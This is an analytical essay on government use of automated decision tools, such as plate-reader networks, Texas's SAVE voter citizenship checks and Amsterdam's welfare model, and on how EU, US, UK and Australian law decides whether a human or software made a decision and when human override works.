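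Some elected sheriffs welcome the arrangement. Operation Stonegarden, a federal programme, pays for local plate readers and for overtime spent on the Border Patrol's priorities. It gave out $342 million over four fiscal years, and Congress has provided $450 million for the next four. Sheriff Mark Dannels of Cochise County, Arizona, said the grants let his deputies merge their mission with the Border Patrol's. A sheriff who openly makes that choice is still exercising local authority, although a county that comes to rely on the money may later find it expensive to withdraw.

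### Number-plate networks that councils left

Many towns bought license plate readers to find stolen cars and wanted suspects. The supplier can link each town's cameras to a wider network, and the settings for who may search that network determine how the cameras are used. Tau and Burke found that the Border Patrol for a time had access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through one supplier, Flock Safety. Some counties also reported searching for plates on behalf of Customs and Border Protection, including some in California and Illinois, which ban sharing such data with federal immigration authorities. A council could therefore be helping immigration enforcement without having voted to do so.

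Several local governments responded by dropping Flock. Austin let its contract lapse in the summer of 2025. In August, the village board of Oak Park, Illinois, voted to end its contract, and nearby Evanston ended its own after the Illinois secretary of state announced that an audit had found CBP using Illinois data. Flock says it has paused its pilot programmes with CBP and another federal agency, so the pressure seems to have affected the company's policy too.

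Ending a contract with Flock was not always simple. Evanston had to order the company to take down cameras it had reinstalled without permission. Denver's city council unanimously rejected an extension in May 2025, but the mayor later used a free extension to continue the programme without a council vote. The council could not block the free extension because its power came from its control of spending.

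A city that leaves one network can also still be monitored through others. The Border Patrol has its own cameras and access to a national network run by the Drug Enforcement Administration. Cook County, Illinois, limits cooperation with ICE on civil immigration cases, but its jail records can still reach the agency through companies that buy them and license access. Lawyers told Jacobs that such contracts can be so complex that local officials do not realise where their data goes.

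### SAVE and the Texas voter rolls

County election officials in Texas faced a federal system, SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), that they had not bought and could not switch off. It was once used mainly to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded it so that states could check registered voters' citizenship in bulk for free. By May 2026 at least 25 states had used it, and 60 million checks had identified about 24,000 potential noncitizens, according to AP's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility* (2026).

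Texas checked the citizenship of more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724. In October 2025 the state sent the names to the counties and told the counties to investigate. The Texas Secretary of State's *Texas Completes Citizenship Verifications in the SAVE Database* describes the procedure. Each flagged voter receives a notice, and the county cancels the registration if the voter does not reply within 30 days. Voters who show proof of citizenship can have their registration restored immediately, even at a polling place.

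The table shows what some counties found or did. The Texas figures come from Votebeat's *Hundreds of Texas voters flagged as potential noncitizens* (2025) and *Texas is cross-referencing its list of potential noncitizen voters* (2026), and from La Nación's *Ciudadanía americana y nuevas reglas para votar en Texas*, which relies on Telemundo's reporting. The Missouri figure comes from ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026).

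| County | Voters flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 had already given the state proof of citizenship |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 confirmed as citizens; 14 noncitizens whom officials had registered by mistake; 58 cancelled after no reply or an undeliverable notice |
| Hidalgo, Texas | 149 | 148 cancelled |
| El Paso, Texas | 165 | None cancelled |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | More than half were citizens |

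By September 2026 Texas had confirmed that 578 of the 2,724 people flagged were citizens and had referred 117 people for investigation of possible illegal voting, as Contreras (2026) reported in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*. The system had therefore wrongly flagged only about one in 31,000 registered voters, but at least one in five of the people it flagged were citizens. Some of the other 2,029 must be noncitizens who never voted, like the 14 in Denton, who had said on the form that they were not eligible. Others may be citizens who moved and never saw the letter.

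Most of the confirmed errors came from a decision about timing. In 506 of the 578 cases, passport information reached SAVE only after Texas had run its check, La Nación reports. ProPublica found that the Department of Homeland Security had rushed SAVE into use while still adding data to it. Texas was among the first states to use it and could also have waited.

SAVE determined whose citizenship was questioned, but the counties had considerable power over what happened next. Hidalgo and El Paso received the same kind of list from the same state office. Hidalgo cancelled the registrations of nearly everyone on its list, while El Paso cancelled none, relying on a federal law that forbids systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election. The counties' choices affected citizens, nine of whom were off the rolls in Fort Bend County during the March primaries.

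State officials in Texas and Missouri also influenced the outcome, because they could decide how to act on flags from the federal SAVE system without federal permission. Texas removes voters without further investigation when it has a strong match, such as a confirmed death record. Its secretary of state, Jane Nelson, considered SAVE's results strong matches but told counties to treat them as weak ones, so that counties would investigate first. Missouri, by contrast, told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results.

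Counties had much less power to find out whether the flags were right. Celia Israel, the elected official who oversees voter registration in Travis County, knew that many people register at the state's driver's licence agency, which keeps copies of their proof of citizenship. She asked Nelson's office for help, and it directed her to the agency, which said state law prevented it from helping her directly. After she wrote again, the state checked her 97 names and found the 11 citizens. No other county had asked for this. The state later extended the check to everyone on the list, but voting rights groups had also sued by then, so Israel's request may not have been the only reason.

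The state, in turn, had trouble getting answers from Washington. In April 2026 Nelson asked federal officials whether they could confirm the citizenship of anyone they had previously identified as a noncitizen. Three months later she had received no reply, according to *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool* (Contreras, 2026). At the end of July the state told counties to reinstate any voters who had already proved their citizenship, but it relied on its own licence records to identify them.

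The problem predates the use of a national system. In 2019 Texas used its own data to flag 95,000 voters, many of whom turned out to be naturalised citizens, and it had to settle a lawsuit. SAVE, the national system, produced a much shorter list, but the state could no longer correct the data itself.

Courts are still deciding whether states may decline to take part. The Justice Department has sued states that refuse to hand over unredacted voter rolls. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expansion of SAVE for violating privacy and voting rights, and a July order from a different judge left its future uncertain. On 9 October another ruling struck down the Justice Department's policy of collecting rolls, running them through SAVE and pressing states to remove voters. That ruling did not affect checks like the one Texas ran on its own initiative.

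### Amsterdam and Boston

Amsterdam's city government spent years developing Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for further investigation, but stopped it before it became routine. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the project, which followed most of the standard advice on building a fair model. The model left out nationality and gender, but in tests it still wrongly flagged men and people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data to correct this. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

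The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed it from the start, but the pilot gave him figures that were hard to dispute. Because the city had built the model itself, its staff could measure the errors for each group without a supplier's permission. The city had also treated the pilot as a real test, and caseworkers could go on assessing applications without the model. Stopping would have been much harder if the city had already dismissed those caseworkers.

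The public in Boston understood the effects of an algorithm for setting school starting times without understanding how it worked. The school district used the algorithm, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to set new times in 2017. The district wanted to let teenagers start later, send younger children home before late afternoon, and spend less on buses. In December it published the timetable, which was to take effect the following autumn. Most schools would have changed their hours, and some primary schools would have started at 7:15. Parents protested, and the superintendent withdrew the plan within weeks.

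The parents could judge the result because it was a time of day. A person flagged by a fraud model usually sees only a letter and cannot tell whether a threshold has changed. The district also announced the whole timetable months in advance, so everyone who stood to lose learned of it at the same time. The mayor appoints Boston's school committee, but the mayor is elected and so had strong reason to listen to thousands of angry parents.

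Kade Crockford and Joi Ito argued in the Boston Globe that the algorithm had only done what school officials asked, and that the dispute was really about the officials' priorities. That seems right, so regaining control did not necessarily produce a better policy. Many teenagers kept the early starts the district had wanted to end, and the parents who protested most effectively were not necessarily those whose children had the worst hours.

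Amsterdam and Boston both had the legal power to stop, and no contract made stopping expensive. Oak Park had that power too, but Texas counties did not, because the state would send them SAVE's list whether or not they trusted it. They could only decide how to treat the people on it. Amsterdam learned what its system would do from a pilot, and Boston from a published timetable, whereas Evanston needed a state audit to learn who was using its data. The Boston school district was also able to drop the new starting times it had obtained from MIT and keep the researchers' program for planning bus routes, which had already saved it money.

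## How the law decides who made the decision

When a Texas county cancels a voter's registration because of SAVE, the cancellation is legally the county's act, although the county has no control over the software. The law has to attribute a decision to somebody so that people have someone to appeal against or demand reasons from. Where software is involved, courts and legislatures use either a formal test of whether a human with the legal power to decide took the final step, or a functional test of whether the software's output determined the result in practice.

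### An officer who takes thirty seconds

Suppose an immigration officer opens an application for a residence permit. The software shows a risk score of 82 and recommends refusing anyone who scores 80 or more. After thirty seconds, the officer clicks to accept the recommendation, and the applicant receives a refusal with the officer's name on it.

Under a formal test, the officer who signs a decision is the one who made it. Canada's Federal Court reasoned this way in *Haghshenas*, a work permit case. The test is predictable and easy to apply, since a court only needs to know who signed. But an agency can also pass it by employing officers to approve the software's output without reviewing it.

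Under a functional test, the fact that the officer decided in thirty seconds proves little by itself. If the police had reported the applicant's passport stolen, any officer might have refused the application that quickly without a score. If the application ran to 40 pages with nothing obviously wrong, the officer cannot have read it, and the score is the most likely reason for the refusal. A court could learn more by comparing similar applicants. If officers refuse 95 percent of people who score 80 or 81 but only 30 percent of those who score 78 or 79, the recommendation is deciding most cases near the threshold. An applicant with only a refusal letter has none of these figures, so the functional test is much harder to use, even though it better identifies who actually made the decision.

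### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which suggests a formal test of whether a person was involved. An agency that had an officer issue refusals based on an automated score could reasonably have thought that the article did not apply.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that assumption much riskier in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a consumer credit case usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors or their weights. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

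The Court considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term the Court read broadly enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, as the calculation was. Third, it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Here the Court relied on the German court's findings that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and that banks almost always refused a loan when it was too low. Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision.

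The effect of human review depends on which step the law treats as the decision. If the refusal is the decision, a bank employee who properly reviews the file can keep it from being solely automated. If the score is the decision, the employee's review comes too late to do that, and matters only because scores have less effect when a lender often disregards them. The same reasoning could apply to the immigration officer. If a score of 80 or more almost always leads to refusal, calculating the score may be the decision, however long officers spend on each file.

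The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender might then have to explain the score without knowing how it was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain it.

The evidence in the case was weaker than the principle. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about what lenders did. That finding is close to an agreement rate, so it does not show how many low-scoring applicants the banks would have refused without the score. The CJEU took the facts from the German court and did not need to examine this question, but a public body defending its own tool could raise it. Comparing applicants just above and just below the threshold would help to answer it.

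When Article 22 applies, it prohibits the automated decision in principle, even if the person has not objected. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies will usually need the last exception. The safeguards must include the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to challenge the decision.

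The SCHUFA ruling can therefore return some authority to elected officials. An agency whose score settles most cases needs a law that permits its use, and cannot adopt the score on its own as an internal tool. Legislatures can pass such a law, since the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a use they may authorise.

### Scores inside public bodies

In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a public body, the Austrian employment service. The service had developed a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the help they were offered. The data protection authority prohibited the program in 2020, but a lower court lifted the prohibition because advisers had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent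 the case back, holding that the advisers' final say was not enough if the program's result largely guided what they did.

This makes override statistics legally important. An agency whose staff changed as few results as the Polish job centre clerks did would struggle to argue that its staff did not draw strongly on the software. It would have to show that they usually reached the same result independently.

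In February 2025 the CJEU explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what people can learn about such a score. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had produced the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested telling people how far different data about them would have changed the outcome. The applicant with a score of 82 might learn, for example, that two more years at the same address would have lowered it to 78. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

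Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied SCHUFA to the employment service, a single body, although the CJEU had emphasised that three parties were involved in SCHUFA: the person, the credit agency and the lender. A ministry that both calculates the score and issues the refusal might still argue that SCHUFA does not fit its case, because it already holds all the information and the gap in legal protection that worried the CJEU is therefore smaller. This argument is weaker still where one authority scores people and another acts on the score, as with the risk reports from the Dutch SyRI system.

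The GDPR does not cover police work on crime, but a 2016 EU directive restricts solely automated decisions there in similar terms. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers' data, the CJEU required officials to check each automated match individually before an authority acts against a passenger. If the official's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authority should generally follow the official's. The Court also ruled out machine-learning systems that can change their own screening criteria without human involvement.

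### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the conditions in which people use the software and mostly leaves aside who made a decision. It attaches duties to "high-risk" systems and lists the uses that count. In migration, these include assessing the risk a person poses on entering the EU (which would cover the immigration officer's risk score), helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and identifying people. In policing, they include assessing someone's risk of offending, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during investigations.

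A listed system can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks and tasks that only prepare for a human assessment, such as indexing files or translating documents. It never covers systems that profile people by using personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or reliability. A supplier therefore could not avoid the duties by presenting the score of 82 as preparation for the officer's decision.

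The supplier initially decides whether a system qualifies for the exemption. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the supplier to document its assessment and allows national authorities to request a copy. Suppliers must also register exempt systems in an EU database, but entries for policing and migration go into a non-public section. An applicant is therefore unlikely to find out that a supplier has classed a tool as preparatory.

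Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. The agency using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty sets a minimum time per case. An agency could train an officer well, give them full power to reject the output, and still assign so many files that they have only thirty seconds for each, though a regulator might then doubt that the oversight was effective.

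The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. An agency may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can remove this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception could help a small border post that has only one trained officer on duty at night. But governments use the technology mostly in these fields, where a false match can lead to an arrest, so broad national exceptions would exempt most uses from the requirement.

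The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, and the July amendment postponed the duties for listed uses. The National Law Review confirms that law enforcement is one of those uses.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions, including on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
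| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in migration, policing and other listed uses, including human oversight and the two-person check |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities, even if their design has not changed |
| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI in older versions of the EU's large border and migration databases |

This timetable gives agencies that move early more time to comply. A police force that starts using a system in November 2027 can wait until August 2030 to comply, provided it does not change the design significantly. A force that starts using the same system in January 2028 may have to comply at once. Until an agency has to comply, officials and applicants must rely mainly on data protection law and national administrative law.

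### "A principal basis" in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued its current AI rules, memorandum M-25-21, in April 2025. The memorandum requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil liberties or safety. The phrase "a principal basis" comes from a memo issued under President Biden, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.

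The safeguards for high-impact AI include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a tool that does not meet them, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement.

OMB's test is functional, since it states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including assessing the risk that individuals pose and identifying suspects in law enforcement, and assessing foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official notifies the chief AI officer in writing that the tool doesn't meet the definition. But the presumption is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency can therefore avoid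 it by denying that its tool plays that role, even though one would expect the memo to presume that it does.

DHS has often exempted tools from the high-impact category. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), so it had exempted 47 percent of the 97. Under the Biden administration's similar rules, DHS (2024) had counted 39 uses as affecting rights or safety and exempted another 27, or 41 percent of the total. The two sets of categories are not identical, but DHS was clearly ready to exempt tools before the current memo.

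For most of the 46 uses, DHS's reason for the exemption was that the AI only supported a decision. It exempted ELITE on the grounds that its AI only standardises addresses, and border surveillance towers on the grounds that they only detect things. Civil liberties groups such as EFF object that the towers can take high-resolution pictures, which the government could analyse later (The Marshall Project, 2026).

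Froude argues that human review cannot remove a tool's influence, because the software has already selected sources and left things out before an officer reads the result, and the officer cannot unsee it. In Froude's view, the words "principal basis" let an agency claim that the AI was never the basis of a decision, however much it shaped that decision, as long as a person technically made the final decision.

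OMB's wording gives critics some support. The memo says "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so an officer's own judgement and a tool's output could both qualify. A separate section on risk includes AI that "silently declines to take an action", which describes a surveillance tower's missed detections. But Froude's argument would cover almost anything an officer reads, and the word "principal" would have no meaning if a result qualified merely because the officer could not forget it.

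The best case for DHS's reading starts with a footnote in the memo, which states that AI can be part of the process in a high-impact field without its output being a principal basis for the decision. If an officer uses ELITE to find an address, confirms it in other records and has separate legal grounds for an arrest, those grounds are the basis for the arrest. DHS also does not exempt every tool whose output a human checks. Its *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* describes a border agency tool that DHS classes as high-impact even though officers verify the results manually. If every search or translation tool needed a full impact assessment, agencies would have less time to examine tools like Mobile Fortify, which DHS classes as high-impact.

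A recent memo on federal recruitment makes a similar case, but sets conditions that DHS's published reasons do not meet. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), writing as head of the government's personnel office, calls the test "functional, not formal". The AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and justifies the decision from it. A nominal review is not enough. The record has to show that the official's own judgement justified the decision, and the official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents. If the official's reasons merely restate the software's, the agency should treat the tool as high-impact.

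Under this standard, the officer's thirty-second review does not exempt the tool. The requirement that the official would reach the same result from the documents also comes close to measuring the tool's influence, though it depends on what the official writes after seeing the output. DHS's explanation for ELITE describes what the tool produces but includes little about how officers justified what they did next. But Kupor's memo applies only to hiring, and it presents its assessments as the personnel office's views, not official OMB determinations.

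The memo's definition of AI leaves another gap because it excludes systems that follow only rules written by humans. It probably excludes ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, which adds up points and looks up the result in a table. Yet the evidence that this tool changed officers' decisions is much better than any public evidence about ELITE. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't have this gap, because it applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not the program counts as AI.

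DHS's own chief AI officer also reviews its exemptions. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can challenge the decision on ELITE. OMB requires agencies to publish a justification for each exemption. But FedScoop found that in July 2026 the border agency CBP withdrew the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a justification, and deleted what it had published about the tool's safeguards. DHS did give a reason when it downgraded a visa database that uses face recognition, and it moved one airport security tool up to high-impact. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

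### Meaningful involvement and fettered discretion in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

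The officer's thirty seconds matter more under this rule than under SCHUFA, because a court or regulator has to judge the quality of what the officer did. But a finding that the officer's involvement was not meaningful has smaller consequences, because the 2025 Act permits most solely automated decisions and keeps tight restrictions mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, the agency has to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The applicant may therefore get a proper review and still be refused.

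The 2025 Act also lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement. A government could use this power to rule out approvals made in thirty seconds or to accept them. The Home Office, whose immigration tools are the subject of Privacy International's complaint, has an interest in the choice.

Even if a decision falls outside data protection law, an older common law rule forbids a public body to fetter its discretion, which means following a policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, because a department that handles many applications may adopt a precise rule as long as it will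 listen to anyone with something new to say.

An immigration department could tell officers to start from the recommendation to refuse people who score 80 or more, but it would act unlawfully if officers refused those people whatever evidence they offered.

A related rule forbids officials to let someone else decide for them. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court overturned the decision because the agriculture minister had effectively made it. An officer who will never depart from a score is in much the same position as the housing minister, although a score, unlike a minister, cannot be questioned as a witness.

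These principles suit recommendation systems well, but they are difficult to enforce. An officer's quick approval of one recommendation does not prove that the officer's mind was closed. Statistics showing that nobody with a score above 80 ever received a permit, however strong the applicant's evidence, would be more persuasive. The American judge in *Velesaca* inferred ICE's no-release policy from similar statistics. Even an applicant who wins the case would usually get only a fresh decision, which could be another refusal.

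### A computer's decision in Australia

Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for a computer program to make some decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. Social security law has a similar provision for the head of the department. These provisions avoid arguments over human involvement, and applicants know whose decision to challenge. But the law attributes the decision to the minister even if the minister has never seen the program's rules.

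Unless a statute says otherwise, Australian courts may find that an agency made no decision if no official actually reached a conclusion. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official used a computer template to generate a letter saying that Pintarich could settle his tax debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000 by a certain date. Pintarich borrowed money and paid, but the tax office then said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and that the official had never concluded that Pintarich should be excused the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that the law should adapt to the way agencies now use technology, and warned that the majority's approach would let agencies disown what they had told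 people by computer.

The immigration officer would easily pass this test, having read a recommendation, concluded that the applicant should not get a permit, and refused the permit. *Pintarich* requires a mental process but sets no standard for how careful it must be, so for a human who clicks "accept" the requirement works much like a formal test. It is most likely to matter when nobody thought about the case at all, and then it can hurt people who relied on what the agency sent them.

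From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require federal agencies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make, and what kinds they use programs to help make by doing something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. An agency would probably have to disclose that it uses a risk score that an officer accepts in thirty seconds, whether or not the officer made the decision.

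## What makes human override work or fail

Many laws on automated decisions rely on an official who can reject what the software proposes. This official can consider facts the software lacks. For example, a caseworker may know that a claimant's savings doubled last month only because an insurer paid for a burnt-out kitchen. If the claimant brings the builder's invoice, the caseworker can read it, ask about it and change the decision. An override also stops a mistake before it takes effect, while an appeal may succeed only after someone has spent two months in detention.

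*Better together*, an article on fairness and the EU's AI Act, presents human oversight as also being a political choice that a society might make even where software could do the checking. One could defend override on that basis even if it never improved accuracy, because people facing detention may want to put their case to somebody who can respond. But this defence also works only if the official has time to listen.

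### Green's argument

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials remain free to reject the output, and others require "meaningful" involvement. Green first objects that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. People follow bad recommendations and reject good ones, and training helps only to a limited extent.

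*Man and machine* (2026) reviews a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen. Participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. On average, when they departed from its advice, they made their predictions worse.

Green's second objection is that an ineffective oversight policy can do harm. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and so adopt software it could not otherwise defend. When a decision goes wrong, the official takes blame for missing the error, and the people who chose the tool escape some of it.

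Green would therefore require agencies to explain, before using a tool, why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and decide whether to approve it. A detention agency, for example, would need evidence that officers with an ordinary caseload catch the tool's mistakes, not just a statement that they may override it.

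### The European Commission's experiment

The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system after a warning that it could lead them to discriminate (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could return borrowed money, then used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" version's inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" version left out.

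In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, as if hiring them or lending to them. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 saw advice from the fair version and 477 saw advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a person they had chosen performed.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those working without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, but with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, the professionals discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

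Participants often rejected the tool's advice, though. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either version of the tool. The treatment of women still depended on which version the researchers supplied, although every participant was free to ignore it. So people can often reject a biased tool's advice, earn less as a result, and still let the tool shift their decisions.

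The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, but the researchers made the test harder for the overseers by deliberately giving them the same facts as the AI, so nobody could override it based on information it lacked. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities.

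They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The warning described a risk but gave no procedure for dealing with it. The screen showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so an instruction to ignore the grades for gender and nationality would have been easy to follow.

### Replies to Green

Green's evidence shows that people often oversee algorithms badly, but it does not show that they cannot do it well. Allegheny County's child welfare staff noticed faulty scores, and about one in ten of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did better than their tool. However, most of the other judges overrode it badly, so these exceptions do not justify the policies Green criticises.

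Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat bad oversight as a design failure. They want organisations to write down who monitors the software, what information those people receive and what they can do about a problem, and then to judge the arrangement by whether it reduces harm. They tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it revealed unclear responsibilities and hidden dependencies. The template is useful for that, but these trials don't show that overseers working under such a plan catch more errors.

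Green's proposal also has a gap, because approval before use cannot reveal a fault that develops afterwards, as Allegheny's did. Green would keep override but have agencies prove that it works before they rely on it. An agency that has designed its oversight as Gaube and colleagues recommend should be better able to do so. The remaining disagreement is mostly about agencies without such evidence, which Green would not let use the tool.

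### Two minutes per case

An official who handles 240 cases in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, assuming no breaks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the total time reviewers have. If a proper review takes five minutes, 240 cases need 1,200 minutes, but the official has 480.

| Minutes for a proper review | Cases one official can review in a shift | Share of the 240 | Officials needed for all 240 |
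|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 100% | 1 |
| 2.5 | 192 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 96 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 48 | 20% | 5 |

Five minutes is not much time to review a detention file. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food stamp administration, assumes that checking a single AI flag takes five minutes, and also tests 2.5 and 10 minutes. Reading a whole detention file would presumably take longer.

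That simulation assumes a fast check is as good as a slow one, so shortening checks lowers their cost without making them worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that suggests this is optimistic. After promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Hurried review can also make a tool look better than it is. If the tool is wrong in 5 percent of the 240 cases, it makes 12 errors a day. A careful official might catch nine of them, while a hurried one might catch only two. Managers who count only the errors that officials report would see a drop from nine to two and might conclude that the software had improved, even though the number of errors getting through each day had risen from three to ten.

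### Information, power and penalties

More time does little to help an official who can see only the score. The official also needs an independent source, such as the original documents, an interview or a telephone call. A summary written by the same software is a poor substitute because it may omit the fact that would have changed the decision. The bail judges who did better than their tool seem to have used facts that it lacked.

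Ordinary reviews can also catch errors the software misses. In the food stamp simulation, a successful review of one category of a case corrects every error in that category, including those the AI cannot detect. When the researchers assumed that such reviews succeed 80 percent of the time, all 27 jurisdictions could get below the target error rate with ordinary reviews alone. But this cost a median of 2.8 times as much as combining ordinary reviews with AI flags. Using both is therefore attractive, provided the agency doesn't cut ordinary reviews once it starts using the flags.

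The official must also have the power to act on what they find. Spanish police who thought VioGén had rated a woman's risk too high could not lower the rating.

Disagreeing with a recommendation should not damage an official's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, K and D, 2026) warns about targets for the number of cases completed, which can penalise overrides without mentioning them. An official with two minutes per case who spends six minutes rejecting one recommendation has used up the time for two others. The penalty grows if the software requires written reasons only for rejections, as the Home Office's IPIC does. An agency could remove the penalty by giving officials credit for the extra minutes.

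### Designs that might help

The simplest change is to make officials record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. Green cites older evidence that this can help. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which *Man and machine* also reviews, people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases when they received algorithmic advice. Committing to a decision first may therefore lead officials to ignore good advice as well as bad.

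Recording an official's first judgement before they see the recommendation also lets an agency compare it with the final decision and see how often the recommendation changed the official's mind. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns the review of software, recommends tracking how many decisions have such a record. But a busy official with two minutes may type "approve" every time just to reach the recommendation. And if only high-scoring files are sent to officials, they can infer much of the recommendation from receiving the file.

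A second official can review the case without knowing what the first decided. Suppose each reviewer misses 40 percent of the tool's errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 16 of every 100 errors get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and accepts it without checking half the time, 28 get through. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other, which is a reason to keep the second review blind. A second review can't help much if both reviewers share a prejudice or read the same misleading record. It also doubles the work, so an agency might reserve it for detention or the loss of a benefit. The AI Act requires a similar two-person check for biometric matches.

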